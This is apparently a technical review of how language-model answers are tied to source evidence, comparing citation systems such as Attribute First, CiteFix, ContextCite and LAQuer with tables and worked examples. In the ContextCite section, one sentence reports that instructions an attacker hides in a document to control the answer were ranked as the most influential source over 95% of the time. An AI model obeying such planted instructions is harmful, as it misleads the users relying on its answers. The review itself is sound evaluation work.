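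| Task | System (Gemini Pro, 2023) | Tokens cited per sentence | AutoAIS | Sentences without a citation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | ALCE | 2,153 | 49.8 | 26.9% |
| | Attribute First, three steps | 65 | 78.7 | 0% |
| | Attribute First, merged | 48 | 89.3 | 0% |
| Summarisation | ALCE | 844 | 88.7 | 3.4% |
| | Attribute First, three steps | 93 | 79.5 | 0% |
| | Attribute First, merged | 75 | 72.8 | 1.5% |

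Slobodkin and colleagues describe the merged variant's citations as 45 times shorter than ALCE's. That figure holds for question answering, but in summarisation the citations were about 11 times shorter. The news articles used for summarisation are much shorter than the web documents used for question answering, so the reader has less to read even when a whole article is cited.

The automatic scores exaggerate the gain in question answering. ALCE's AutoAIS was 49.8, but human annotators found that 87.6% of its sentences had full support. Part of the difference probably comes from sentences without citations, which made up more than a quarter of ALCE's output. The human score can hardly have counted them as failures. Another likely cause is the length of the documents. In *GenerationPrograms*, Wan, Hirsch and colleagues (2025) used the same 45 test questions but replaced the usual entailment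 model with GPT-4o, because the documents exceed the usual model's input limit. In summarisation, where the cited texts were much shorter, ALCE's automatic and human scores were within a point of each other.

For the human evaluation, Slobodkin and colleagues hired six crowdworkers who had passed a qualification round. The workers judged each sentence by AIS, which counts partial support as a failure. The software recorded how long they took.

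| Task | System | Human-judged support | Checking time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | ALCE | 87.6% | 59 seconds |
| | Attribute First, merged | 94.4% | 35 seconds |
| Summarisation | ALCE | 89.3% | 47 seconds |
| | Attribute First, merged | 79.9% | 22 seconds |

Checking time fell by 41% in question answering and 53% in summarisation, far less than citation length did. Besides reading the cited text, checkers evidently spend much of their time on other tasks, such as understanding the claim and deciding whether the evidence is good enough.

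Annotators rated the text's fluency at 4.9 out of 5 for both tasks, compared with 4.9 and 4.7 for ALCE, but rated the answers slightly less helpful (4.5 against 4.7).

These tests are small, with 45 questions and 65 sets of news articles. The annotators also disagreed fairly often, with a Fleiss' kappa of 0.37 on a sample of 101 sentences, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The difference in time is large enough that these limitations hardly matter, but the changes of seven or nine points in the support rate are less certain.

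### What the failed citations were missing

Annotators judged 109 sentences unsupported. About 42% of these had partial support, and the missing detail was usually in the same source sentence as the cited span or an adjacent one. In one example, the generated sentence named Obama, but the cited span mentioned only "the president".

The prompt for the third step makes this kind of error easy. In the formula, the next sentence depends only on the chosen spans and the earlier sentences. But the prompt shows the spans highlighted inside their documents, so the model can also read the text around them. It could write "It reopened in 2021 with new cables", because "with new cables" comes directly after span 3 in the article. The article would support the whole sentence, but the cited span wouldn't cover the new cables. Wang and colleagues suspect that fine citations can more generally separate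 a sentence from the neighbouring sentences it needs to support a claim.

Slobodkin and colleagues reply that readers can always look at the rest of the document, and that this takes little effort when the missing detail is nearby. This is a good answer for the partly supported sentences. If the same 42% applies to the summaries, reading the surrounding text would resolve about 8 of the 20 failures in every hundred sentences, raising the support rate to about 88%, practically the same as ALCE's.

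The reply doesn't help with the other 58%, for which annotators found no partial support in the citation. But the reader still has less to read on average, even with these failures. *Attributable by Construction* (Guan, 2026) gives the average length of a set of articles in the same news collection as about 1,200 words, or some 1,600 tokens. If every failed citation makes the reader read the entire set, the expected reading length for the merged variant is 75 + 0.201 × 1,600, or about 400 tokens per sentence, compared with 844 for an ALCE reader before any failures.

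A reader who doesn't notice the gaps, however, will accept 20 insufficiently supported sentences in every hundred, compared with 11 under ALCE.

A wider highlight is an obvious remedy, but its value depends on the model. When Slobodkin and colleagues extended every span to the full source sentence, the merged variant's AutoAIS on summaries rose only from 72.8 to 75.0. They had also fine-tuned PRIMERA, a much smaller model with 447 million parameters. In one version, it selected and grouped the spans in a single step, and there the same change raised AutoAIS from 48.9 to 83.9. The small model often stopped its spans too early, while Gemini's missing evidence was mostly outside the sentence it had cited. (Some of the gain may also come from giving the entailment model grammatical sentences instead of fragments.)

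### Keeping the writer away from the rest of the source

Several later systems prevent the model from borrowing uncited details by hiding the surrounding text while it writes.

ReClaim, the system of Xia and colleagues, alternates between copying source sentences and writing a claim from them, without an overall plan. One version uses two separately trained copies of Llama 3 8B. The first receives all the retrieved passages and selects the next reference, and constrained decoding makes it copy complete sentences exactly. The second writes the next claim and receives only the references chosen so far and the claims already written. Xia and colleagues report a citation accuracy of 90%.

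Citing evidence that supports a claim is easier than citing the same evidence an annotator would choose. In *Explicit Evidence Grounding via Structured Inline Citation Generation*, Yeginbergen, Wührl and colleagues (2026) measured how closely ReClaim's citations overlapped with reference evidence on three question sets. The overlap F1 ranged from 34 to 58 with Qwen3-8B and from 10 to 42 with the larger Gemma 3 12B. However, the paper describes ReClaim as writing the claim before the evidence, so these results may not reflect the evidence-first order.

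In GenerationPrograms, Wan and colleagues replace the groups of spans with short programs. GPT-4o receives the source sentences already numbered and writes one line of code for each sentence of the answer. For the second Harnley sentence, this might be

fusion(S34, S41, instruction="Say when the bridge reopened and how many people use it now")

A separate call then carries out the instruction using only the sentences named in the program, and these become the citation. A program can fuse, paraphrase, shorten or copy sentences, and one operation can use another's output as its input. Attribute First specifies only which spans to combine, while the instruction also specifies what to take from them, which helps a reader see why a sentence was cited.

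Wan and colleagues compared this with a version of ALCE that cites individual sentences. On the 45 questions, citation F1 was 82.8 for the programs and 54.0 for ALCE. On news summaries, it was 90.0 for the programs and 55.2 for ALCE. Every sentence of the programs' output had a citation, while ALCE left 36% of its sentences uncited on the 45 questions.

The programs' answers scored lower than ALCE's (32.3 against 39.9) on the standard measure of correctness, which counts the word sequences an answer shares with a reference answer. But GPT-4o rated the two almost equally correct (86.7 and 87.5), and two human annotators who compared 25 pairs of answers with the references rated the programs' answers higher, at 4.3 out of 5 against 3.8. The lower score for shared wording seems to reflect a difference in style. *Learning to Plan and Generate Text with Citations* (2024) offers some further evidence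 that planning helps models cite without writing worse text. Training models to cite improved the summaries of those that first planned a list of questions for the text to answer, and slightly harmed the summaries of those that didn't plan.

### Choosing claims instead of spans

When three articles report the same fact, Attribute First treats their wordings as three unrelated spans. Guan addresses this by selecting claims instead of spans. Claude Opus 4.8 breaks each document into small claims that make sense alone and copies a quotation for each. Software locates each quotation and merges equivalent claims from different documents, so that the merged claim keeps all its sources. The system picks the most important claims, and the model writes the summary from their text. A final check repairs or removes sentences that their citations don't support.

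Guan ran this system, Attribute First and a system that cites passages on the same model. Three annotators judged 255 claims from each.

| System (Claude Opus 4.8, 2026) | Claims with full support | Checking time per claim | Tokens cited per claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passage citations | 68% | 31 seconds | 95 |
| Attribute First | 82% | 14 seconds | 34 |
| Guan's claim-based system | 89% | 9 seconds | 22 |

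On news summaries, Attribute First has better support than the baseline here, but it had worse support than the baseline in the 2024 study. The newer model may be part of the reason, but the baselines also differ. In the 2024 study, ALCE cited entire articles, which rarely leave out any of the evidence. The baseline here cites 95-token passages, which can easily miss part of it, so the reader gets more text than with spans but less support.

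Guan's annotators saw only the cited text and couldn't open the rest of the article. Their times therefore measure how quickly someone can judge a citation, and don't include searching the rest of the article when the cited text fails to support the claim.

When a fact had evidence in several documents, the merging helped Guan's system find 64% of the relevant sources, compared with 38% for Attribute First. It also made disagreements between articles easier to spot. On a collection chosen for conflicting reports, the system's summaries presented and attributed both sides of 61% of the conflicts, compared with 22% for Attribute First. But when the model rewrote claims to stand alone, it sometimes filled in a wrong detail, such as a name or a date. This happened in 12% of a sample of claims.

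Guan also tested whether the order matters by itself. A control version used the same claims and the same writer but assigned citations after the summary was complete. Citation precision fell only from 84 to 79. Coverage suffered more, since 11% of the sentences had no citation. Most of the accuracy therefore seems to come from having good units to cite, while choosing them first ensures that every sentence has something to check.

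### When the chosen evidence doesn't answer the question

A system that may write only from its chosen evidence has nothing useful to write if the documents are poor and the evidence is irrelevant. Singh, Chang and colleagues (2025) encountered this problem with *Ai2 Scholar QA*, a free public service that answers scientific questions from research papers. The model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, first extracts verbatim quotations from each paper, a step taken from Attribute First. It then sorts them into the sections of an outline and writes the report section by section. Readers can often click a citation to see the quotations behind it.

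At first, the model could use only the quotations. When the search found nothing relevant enough, the model discussed the quotations it had and left the question unanswered. Many questions also needed background that no quotation supplied. Singh and colleagues therefore let the model write from memory where the quotations were insufficient, with the label "LLM Memory" in place of a source. Readers can see from the label that there is no passage to check, but they have to find the evidence themselves.

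## Locating supporting text after the answer is written

Ai2 Scholar QA chooses the quotations for its cited sentences before writing them, so it can label the remaining sentences as written from the model's memory. Post-hoc localization has no record of which quotations each sentence was based on, so it has to determine which source text supports each statement and which statements have no support. But it works on text from any model, and it can't make the answer worse because it doesn't change the wording.

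Some methods compare only the text of the answer with the text of the source. Others examine the model that wrote the answer, or run it again on altered documents, to find out which source sentences it used. Those sentences usually support the claim, but if the model misread one, that sentence shows the claim is wrong.

### Searching for the closest match

The simplest method splits the answer into claims, scores every source sentence against each claim, and cites the sentence with the highest score. The score can be the number of words the sentence and the claim share. It can also come from an embedding model, which turns each text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists, or from an entailment model like the one AutoAIS uses.

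Suppose the article about the Harnley footbridge also contains this sentence:

- D: "The council had hoped that the Harnley footbridge would carry about 3,000 people a day."

The claim "The Harnley footbridge now carries about 3,000 people a day" has ten words. D shares eight of them, C seven, A four and B three. Matching by word overlap therefore leads to citing D, which only reports what the council hoped for. C has the actual count but shares fewer words with the claim because it doesn't name the bridge.

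An embedding model may well make the same mistake, because it measures roughly whether two sentences are about the same thing, and a hope and a fact can be. An entailment model should reject D, since hoping for 3,000 people doesn't imply getting them. But it may also reject C, which doesn't identify the bridge, because decontextualization added the name only to the claim. Scoring each sentence together with its neighbours would help, but would make the citation longer.

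*CiteFix* (Maheshwari, Tenneti and Nakkiran, 2025) compares several scoring methods for replacing citations in a question-answering product being developed at Amazon. An LLM called Model C wrote the answers and cited retrieved documents. Each method then ranked the same documents, as wholes rather than sentence by sentence, and chose replacement citations from them. Human auditors who knew the subject checked the results on 50 questions. A question counted as a success only if the answer was relevant, complete and properly supported by its citations. All figures are relative to Model C's own citations.

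| How the method picks a document | Successful questions | Facts correctly cited |
|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | +12.7% | +12.0% |
| Word overlap, plus relevance to the question | +15.5% | +13.6% |
| BERTScore | +2.6% | +3.2% |
| BERTScore with extra training | +15.8% | +13.7% |
| Asking an LLM for the best document | +1.9% | +7.0% |

BERTScore pairs each token of the claim with the most similar token in the document and averages the similarities:

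score(x, d) = (1/n) Σᵢ maxⱼ e(xᵢ) · e(dⱼ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the claim's tokens, the dⱼ are the document's tokens, and e gives a token's embedding, which also depends on the words around it. This method did much worse than counting shared words until Maheshwari and colleagues trained the embedding model for the task.

Each training example had a claim, a document that supports it, and one that doesn't. To make some of the wrong documents hard to reject, the researchers paired a document with one of its close neighbours (between the third and the fourteenth most similar) and had an LLM write a fact that only the first contained. The training therefore taught the model to distinguish a document that supports a claim from a similar one that doesn't, and the gain in correctly cited facts rose from 3.2% to 13.7%.

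With 50 questions, a gain of 2.6% is about one question, so the small differences in the table mean little. The larger differences suggest that an untrained similarity score is a poor measure of support.

### Asking a model to copy out the evidence

A language model can do the searching instead. It receives the source, the answer and one claim, with instructions to copy the words in the source that support the claim or to reply that there are none. As in Attribute First, software then searches the source for the copied words to catch misquotations.

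Unlike sentence ranking, this method can return several short spans from different places. The model also takes the surrounding text as input, so it can identify which bridge C is about.

The model might copy the end of the evidence in C as "about 3,000 people per day", with "per" instead of "a". An exact string search would reject this harmless slip. A search that tolerates one changed word would accept it, but would also accept "about 8,000 people a day". It is safer to use the tolerant search only to find the passage, and then show the reader the source's own words. Very short quotations are also a problem because they can occur more than once. For example, "the Harnley footbridge" is in both A and D.

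D passes even an exact search as easily as C, so the method depends on the model's judgement of what counts as support.

The last row of the CiteFix table is for a minimal version of this approach, in which the LLM returned only a document number. Maheshwari and colleagues asked for no reasoning, to save time and money. The LLM was also Model C itself, so it was correcting its own mistakes. A stronger model that was allowed to reason could well do much better.

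### Matching the model's hidden states

Each layer of a language model represents a token as a list of numbers, called a hidden state, which also reflects the text before it. When a model copies a phrase from a document, the hidden states of the copy tend to resemble those of the original. *Peering into the Mind of Language Models* (Phukan, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2024) uses this resemblance to trace copied text. The method passes the document, the question and the finished answer through a model once and takes the hidden states from a single layer.

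The method first identifies which words of the answer were copied from a document. It compares the hidden states of answer and document tokens by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction and 0 when they are unrelated. An answer token counts as copied if its similarity to some document token is above a fixed threshold.

To find where a copied phrase came from, the method averages the hidden states over the phrase and looks for the document tokens closest to that average. It then tries windows of different lengths around each of these tokens and cites the window whose average best matches the phrase's.

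The phrase "about 3,000 people a day" occurs word for word in both C and D, so a string search matches both. Hidden states can in principle distinguish them, because the state of "3,000" in D also reflects the words "had hoped".

Phukan and colleagues found that their method identified copied words better than GPT-4 did on answers that people had assembled from quotations, and about as well on answers from commercial search engines. Their test of where the words came from counted a citation as correct if it pointed to the right paragraph, which is too coarse to show much about whether a highlight of a few words is in the right place.

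The method also covers only text that the model copied word for word. It could trace the figure of 3,000, but not the cause of the closure where the answer rewords it. A window is one continuous stretch of text, so if a claim depends on both B and C, the window can include both only if they are close together.

### Removing sentences to see what the answer depended on

In SelfCite, Chuang and colleagues used context ablation to score citations that a model had already proposed. Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues (2024), in *ContextCite*, had earlier used it to find the citations in the first place. Their algorithm has four steps:

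1. Divide the source into sentences, and make a number of random versions of it. Each sentence has an even chance of staying in each version.
2. For each version, calculate the probability p that the model would write exactly the same statement, as in SelfCite. Convert p to log-odds, log(p / (1 − p)), which can take any value and so suits a linear model better than a probability does.
3. Fit a linear model that predicts the log-odds from the sentences left in: b + w₁v₁ + … + w_d v_d. Here vᵢ is 1 if sentence i stayed and 0 if it didn't, so the weight wᵢ estimates how much sentence i contributes.
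4. Cite the sentences with the largest weights.

The fitting method, LASSO, adds a penalty proportional to the sum of the weights' absolute values. The penalty pushes small weights to exactly zero, which is appropriate because most statements depend on only a few sentences.

Take the statement "It reopened in 2021 and now carries about 3,000 people a day", and a source that consists only of A, B, C and D. Eight versions of it might give these (invented) results:

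| Sentences left in | Log-odds of the statement |
|---|---|
| None | −20 |
| A, B | −14 |
| A, C | −14 |
| A, D | −18 |
| B, C | −8 |
| B, D | −12 |
| C, D | −14 |
| All four | −8 |

Because these versions are balanced, each sentence's weight before the penalty is the average with that sentence minus the average without it. For B, that is −10.5 − (−16.5), or 6. C gets 5 and A gets 0. D gets 1 because the model can take the 3,000 from it when C is missing. If the penalty takes 1 off each positive weight, B is left with 5, C with 4 and D with 0. ContextCite would then correctly cite B and C, although D scored higher than C on word overlap.

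In a real example, Llama 3 8B answered a question about the weather in Antarctica from a source of 98 sentences. Thirty-two random versions of the source were enough to show that two sentences accounted for most of the answer. So few versions can determine all 98 weights because the number needed is of the order of k log d, where d is the number of sentences in the source and k is the number that matter to the statement. If k is small, a much longer source needs only slightly more versions.

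#### Where the method fails

The linear model assumes that a sentence contributes the same amount whatever else is in the source. Cohen-Wang and colleagues expect this to fail when many sentences contain the same information. The Harnley numbers show how badly. Suppose that n sentences each state the current figure of 3,000, and that having at least one of them adds 6 to the log-odds. Removing one makes a difference only when all the others are missing too, which happens in one out of every 2ⁿ⁻¹ versions on average. Before the penalty, the expected weight of each is therefore

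6 / 2ⁿ⁻¹

With two such sentences, each gets 3. With five, each gets less than 0.4, and a penalty of 1 reduces them all to zero. The figure that the source repeats most often would then have no citation. This could easily happen with several news reports of the same event.

A statement can also depend on the source indirectly. If an answer says that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34, the model can get his age from its own earlier statement, so removing his date of birth from the source may have little effect on the age it gives. Removing a fact also has little effect if the model learned it in training, even when the source states it plainly.

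Deleting a sentence can change the meaning of those that remain. Without B, "the deck" in C might be a ship's deck, so C is weaker evidence.

The opposite error is giving a high weight to text that doesn't support the answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also used ContextCite to score single words instead of sentences. In one example, Llama 3 8B correctly answered that a football game had no points in the third quarter. A word in the phrase "After a scoreless third quarter" got the highest score, 14.1. But the next highest, 7.1, went to a word in "After a scoreless first quarter", which is not evidence about the third. An extreme case is an instruction that an attacker hides in a document to control the answer. ContextCite ranked such text as the most influential source more than 95% of the time, although it is not evidence for the answer.

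This can help a reader. If the model took the 3,000 from D, ContextCite would show D, and the reader would see the mistake. A method that looks for supporting text would cite C, and the reader would not learn that the model had been right by luck.

Influence scores can also help with the separate task of checking whether the source supports an answer. Cohen-Wang and colleagues showed Llama 3 8B only the highest-scoring sentences and asked it whether its own answer was correct. The model separated right answers from wrong ones considerably better than when it saw the whole source.

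### Learning the same scores from attention

Running the model dozens of times for each answer takes a lot of compute. Cohen-Wang, Chuang and Madry (2025), in *Learning to Attribute with Attention*, therefore looked for the same information in attention weights, which the model computes anyway. When a model writes a token, each attention head gives every earlier token a weight that determines how much information the head takes from it. A model can have hundreds of heads, and only some of them have weights that indicate the source of an answer.

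In one example, the small model Phi-3.5-mini was given a football report and listed a kicker's three field goals, of 27, 21 and 25 yards. One attention head put high weights on those three numbers in the report, while two others attended to unrelated words. Averaging over all the heads gave the top score to a seemingly arbitrary token.

Their method, AT2, learns how far to trust each head. The score of a source sentence s is

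score(s) = Σ θₕ × attentionₕ(s)

where the sum runs over all the heads in all the layers, attentionₕ(s) is the attention that head h pays to the sentence while the model writes the statement, and θₕ is the learned trust in that head. To learn these coefficients, Cohen-Wang and colleagues took 2,000 examples, tried 32 random removals on each, and chose the coefficients whose scores best predicted the effects. For a new answer, AT2 needs no removals, only the attention weights.

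AT2's scores were about as accurate as scores computed by running new removals for every answer. Coefficients learned from general instructions worked about as well as ones learned from the task itself, so a developer could train AT2 once for a model and use it on many tasks.

AT2 learns to predict the effects of removal, so it too measures influence rather than support. It also needs the model's attention weights, which companies don't usually provide for closed models. A developer could pass the finished answer through an open model instead, but the scores would describe what the open model relies on.

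A single attention head is sometimes enough to locate the supporting text. *On Mechanistic Circuits for Extractive Question-Answering* (2025) uses one in the model Vicuna that attends almost exclusively to the words in the source that contain the answer. This works for extractive questions, whose answer is a phrase in the source.

*Model Internals-based Answer Attribution for Trustworthy Retrieval-Augmented Generation* presents another method of this kind, MIRAGE. It first finds the words in the answer that depend on the documents, then looks for the documents that contributed to them. MIRAGE requires no citation for words the model would have written without the documents.

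Locating support is harder when a model reasons before it answers, because the answer may draw mostly on that reasoning. Cohen-Wang and colleagues also applied AT2 to a reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Qwen-7B, and scored the sentences of its reasoning as possible sources. These scores help explain the answer, but a reader who wants to check a fact needs a document, so the system would also have to trace the reasoning back to its sources.

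### Correcting and trimming citations that are already there

Post-hoc methods can also improve citations that a model produced while writing. In the CiteFix study, when Model C's citations did not support a fact, another document the model had seen supported it about 80% of the time. Citing that document instead fixes the error without changing the answer.

Maheshwari and colleagues replaced each claim's citations with the same number of top-ranked documents. The correction therefore can't add a second document when a claim cites one but needs two, and it leaves invented facts with a citation.

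They tested their two best methods on four models. Each figure is the change in the share of facts correctly cited, compared with Model C without correction.

| Model that wrote the answer | No correction | Word overlap plus relevance | Trained BERTScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model C | 0 | +13.6% | +13.7% |
| Model A | +5.4% | +16.0% | +9.8% |
| Qwen 2.5 14B | +8.4% | +9.7% | +8.7% |
| Model B | +14.9% | +10.7% | +15.0% |

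Model B cited best before any correction, and word overlap made its citations worse by replacing good ones with bad ones. The trained method barely improved them. Today's models may well cite better than any of these, so correction could help them less and harm them more. It would be safer to test first whether the existing citation supports the claim, and to replace it only if it doesn't.

Other systems only remove citations. *MEGAMEM* (Song, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes a search system for very large collections of company records. GPT-5.4 writes an answer from the retrieved passages, then in a separate step keeps only the documents that directly support it. Across 500 questions, this step reduced the average number of reported documents from 5.00 to 2.31. Answer quality stayed the same because the step doesn't change the answer.

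A shorter list is better only if the valid documents stay on it. On 400 of the questions, the share of reported documents judged invalid fell from 77.4% to 76.0%. If these averages hold for all 500, a typical list went from 3.9 invalid and 1.1 valid documents to 1.8 invalid and 0.6 valid. The step would then have removed valid documents at almost the same rate as invalid ones, about half of each.

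### Reasoning steps that no source states

An answer can also contain conclusions. "The bridge was closed for about two years" follows from A and B together, though it appears in neither, so a good post-hoc step would cite both. "The repairs were probably overdue" is the model's own inference and is best left uncited.

*Multimodal Fact-Level Attribution for Verifiable Reasoning* (Wan, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested how models handle such sentences when the source is a video with sound. Each citation gives a moment or stretch of the video and marks the evidence as visual or audible. The questions came from two sets: WorldSense, which is mostly about recognising what happens, and Video-MMMU, which requires more reasoning and often concerns technical material such as graphs. In one condition, the models cited while writing. In the other, they wrote an answer without citations, then were given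 it back and told to add citations without changing the text.

Coverage is the share of checkable sentences with at least one citation. Attribution is an F1 score for how well the citations support the individual facts in those sentences. The overall score is coverage multiplied by attribution, calculated for each answer and then averaged.

| Gemini 3 Pro | Coverage | Attribution | Overall score |
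|---|---|---|---|
| Recognition, citing while writing | 78.3 | 64.9 | 51.7 |
| Recognition, citing afterwards | 97.0 | 67.1 | 65.2 |
| Reasoning, citing while writing | 63.4 | 67.3 | 41.8 |
| Reasoning, citing afterwards | 68.0 | 43.7 | 36.9 |

On the recognition questions, the second pass helped mainly because it found uncited sentences. If attribution had stayed at 64.9, the higher coverage alone would have raised the overall score to about 63.

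On the reasoning questions, coverage rose slightly but the citations became much worse. In one example, the answer said that a circuit had reached a steady state, with a current of 2 amperes. When the model cited while writing, it gave one citation, to the moment when an oscilloscope shows the current. The post-hoc version kept that citation but added others for separate parts of the sentence, such as one to an introductory image for the words "the circuit". Wan and colleagues found that the second pass often cited arbitrary moments like this for steps of abstract reasoning.

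The other two Gemini models showed the same pattern, with higher overall scores on recognition and lower ones on reasoning. But all four Qwen models scored higher with post-hoc citation on both tasks. While writing, they had cited only about a quarter to a half of their checkable sentences, so they had much more to gain from a second pass. (The remaining model, Molmo2, scored lower on both.)

The two conditions attach citations to different text. The post-hoc citations belong to answers that the models wrote without having to cite anything, and such answers may contain more claims that nothing in the video supports. The scoring, however, is lenient towards forced citations, because it leaves out sentences that consist entirely of reasoning, so a pointless citation on one of them doesn't lower the score.

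The prompt probably also contributed to the problem. It included an instruction to add a citation wherever a factual claim lacked one, but no instruction for claims with no evidence in the video, so a model following the prompt had to cite something even for those claims.

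## Locating support only for the fact a reader asks about

On-demand localization looks for evidence only after a reader selects some words, and only for those words, whereas a post-hoc pass over a whole answer looks for evidence for every sentence, including those nobody will check.

The generated sentences in LAQuer contained an average of 2.6 facts, so a citation for a whole sentence usually also covers facts the reader never doubted.

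Most readers check very little. *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (2026) found that only 1% of visits to pages with one of Google's AI Overviews led to a click on a source cited in the overview. Ouyang and Narechania (2026), in *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, asked 12 students to judge the accuracy of answers from nine AI systems of mid-2025. Even with that instruction, the students hovered over about 22% of ChatGPT's references and clicked on about 12%, the highest rates of the nine. So most citations that a system prepares in advance go unread. (Waiting does nothing for readers who never ask, of course.)

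If a system could predict which facts readers will doubt, it could prepare evidence for only those. Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *U-Lens*, had 12 people read answers from Qwen3-8B and highlight whatever seemed uncertain. Exact dates, numbers and names often made them suspicious, and a system could predict those doubts. But their doubts also depended on what they already knew and where they expected language models to make mistakes, and a system has no access to either.

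Some readers in U-Lens questioned a whole paragraph, or how two statements fit together, rather than a single fact. One asked why an answer said that something was first detected in 1968 after saying that people observed it in 1054, and evidence for either date alone wouldn't explain the discrepancy.

At least one commercial product, Perplexity, offers something similar. According to AI Design Patterns' *Perplexity's citations teardown*, updated in June 2026, users can highlight a passage and choose "Check sources" to look for evidence for it. The option appears only after they select text, so many may never find it.

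### From highlighted words to source spans

LAQuer takes as input the source documents, the answer, the words the reader has highlighted and any citations the answer already has. The reader can highlight several separate phrases, because the words for one fact are often scattered across a sentence. For example, a reader checking the traffic figure in "It reopened in 2021 and now carries about 3,000 people a day" might highlight "It" and "now carries about 3,000 people a day".

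GPT-4o first rewrites the selection as a sentence that makes sense on its own, "The Harnley footbridge now carries about 3,000 people a day". Software then matches the words of this sentence to those of the answer. It finds "The Harnley footbridge" in the answer's first sentence, which the reader did not select, and adds that phrase to the highlight.

Extending the highlight matters if the answer already has citations, because Hirsch and colleagues use them to narrow the search. The second sentence cites spans from B and C, and the extended highlight adds the first sentence's citation of A, which names the footbridge. The system therefore searches only three short spans instead of 1,200 words. It searches the cited documents if the answer has ALCE-style citations, and all the documents if the answer has none.

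Hirsch and colleagues tried two search methods. In the first, GPT-4o copies the shortest stretches of source text that together support the rewritten fact. For the traffic figure, it could return "The Harnley bridge reopened in 2021" and "Counters on the deck now record about 3,000 people a day", a total of 17 words. If a copied stretch doesn't match the source exactly, the software looks for a close match. If that fails too, it repeats the prompt up to five times. If none of those attempts works, it uses the original citation, or all the documents if there was none.

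The second way is the hidden-state matching of Phukan and colleagues, here with Llama 3.1 8B and windows of up to 30 tokens.

### How well it works

In their main test, Hirsch and colleagues simulated readers' highlights instead of collecting them. They had GPT-4o split each answer into facts, then matched each fact to words in the answer and treated those words as a highlight. They sampled ten facts from each of 45 answers and 65 news summaries. About two-thirds of the highlights were simple clauses, and most of the rest were phrases. Real readers' highlights may be less tidy, since readers in U-Lens often hesitated over how much to select.

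These are the results for question answering. The last two columns give the percentage of facts that the citation supports according to AutoAIS, first with the fact as written in the answer and then with the decontextualized fact.

| How the answer was generated | Text shown to the reader | Content words per fact | Fact as written | Decontextualized fact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without citations | All documents | 4,637 | 69.5 | 71.0 |
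| | Spans from GPT-4o | 38 | 65.1 | 65.4 |
| | Spans from hidden states | 25 | 19.0 | 18.0 |
| With ALCE | Cited documents | 2,346 | 50.8 | 55.6 |
| | Spans from GPT-4o | 42 | 56.8 | 52.8 |
| | Spans from hidden states | 27 | 13.0 | 12.8 |
| With Attribute First | Cited spans | 43.3 | 88.0 | 83.9 |
| | Spans from GPT-4o | 17.3 | 83.0 | 69.6 |
| | Spans from hidden states | 14.3 | 46.6 | 37.8 |

For an answer without citations, the GPT-4o prompt cut the text a reader must read to check each fact by more than 99%, while AutoAIS fell by only 4.4 points. On Attribute First's output, the prompt cut that text by 60% and AutoAIS fell by 5 points.

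Hidden-state matching did far worse. Even in the easiest setting, where Attribute First had already narrowed the source to a few spans, it supported fewer than half of the facts. For a sentence about the coming term of the US Supreme Court, it returned some relevant words and a sentence about Lois Lerner, a tax official in an unrelated scandal. Phukan and colleagues had tested the method only on finding the right paragraph, which is much easier than finding the right few words. The comparison isn't quite fair, because Llama 3.1 8B is a much smaller model than GPT-4o and Hirsch and colleagues had to rewrite the code themselves.

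When GPT-4o narrowed Attribute First's citations, support was 69.6% for decontextualized facts and 83.0% for the facts as written. On news summaries, it was 42.4% and 71.5%. This is partly because Attribute First's spans often lack the name or event that the rewritten fact includes, so a search confined to those spans can't find it. *Concise and Sufficient Sub-Sentence Citations for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2025) notes the same gap in citations of full sentences. In its example, LongCite cites a sentence about a reef that doesn't identify the reef.

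### What the human check changes

Hirsch and colleagues also judged 160 examples themselves, 20 for each kind of citation on each task. They judged only decontextualized facts. The AutoAIS scores shown here beside their verdicts cover the full test set, not just the 160 examples.

| Task | Text shown to the reader | AutoAIS | Human-judged support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question answering | All documents | 71.0 | 90.9 |
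| | GPT-4o's spans from all documents | 65.4 | 59.5 |
| | Attribute First's spans | 83.9 | 53.6 |
| | GPT-4o's spans from Attribute First's | 69.6 | 50.2 |
| Summarisation | All documents | 84.5 | 91.5 |
| | GPT-4o's spans from all documents | 49.7 | 39.0 |
| | Attribute First's spans | 58.0 | 54.3 |
| | GPT-4o's spans from Attribute First's | 42.4 | 31.6 |

Hirsch and colleagues say that the AutoAIS and human results show similar trends. That seems right for summarisation but not for question answering, where Attribute First's spans score well above the full documents on AutoAIS but 37 points below them with human judges. The standard errors for question answering are at most 9 points, far too small to explain a gap that large.

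AutoAIS scores for the full documents are probably too low because the documents are much too long for its entailment model. This would also explain why ALCE's AutoAIS score rose from 50.8 to 56.8 when GPT-4o narrowed the citations, even though an extract can hardly support a fact better than the documents it comes from.

If so, the 4.4-point drop for answers without citations makes the method look much safer than it is. According to the human verdicts, support fell from 91% to 60%. The method still helps a reader who would otherwise start with 4,637 content words and no citation, but the highlighted text is not enough to support about two facts in five.

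### Does the shorter citation save reading?

The reading-length formula, c + (1 − s) × F, can show whether narrowing Attribute First's citations is worthwhile. The figures below are this report's calculations from LAQuer's averages for question answering, and Hirsch and colleagues don't report them. All lengths are in content words.

Narrowing the citation shortens it by 26 words, from 43.3 to 17.3, and lowers the support rate by 5 percentage points, from 88% to 83%. It therefore reduces the total reading only if F, the number of words a reader reads after a failed citation, is less than 520 (26 / 0.05).

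A reader can also start with the short span, move to the longer citation if the span isn't enough, and open the documents only if that fails too. The longer citation contains the short one, so only the 12% of facts that it doesn't support would send the reader to the documents. The expected length is then

17.3 + 0.17 × 43.3 + 0.12 × F

This table compares the three ways of reading for different values of F. The first value might be the length of a long paragraph around the citation, and the last is the average length of all the documents.

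| What the reader reads | F = 100 | F = 520 | F = 4,637 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short span, then the fallback text | 34 | 106 | 806 |
| Longer citation, then the fallback text | 55 | 106 | 600 |
| Short span, then longer citation, then the fallback text | 37 | 87 | 581 |

If the fallback is the full set of documents, going straight from the short span to the documents is clearly the worst choice. Adding the longer citation as a middle step makes starting with the short span the best choice, though only by 19 words. The middle step is worthwhile when F is more than about 147 words. Below that, the reader may as well go straight from the short span to the surrounding text.

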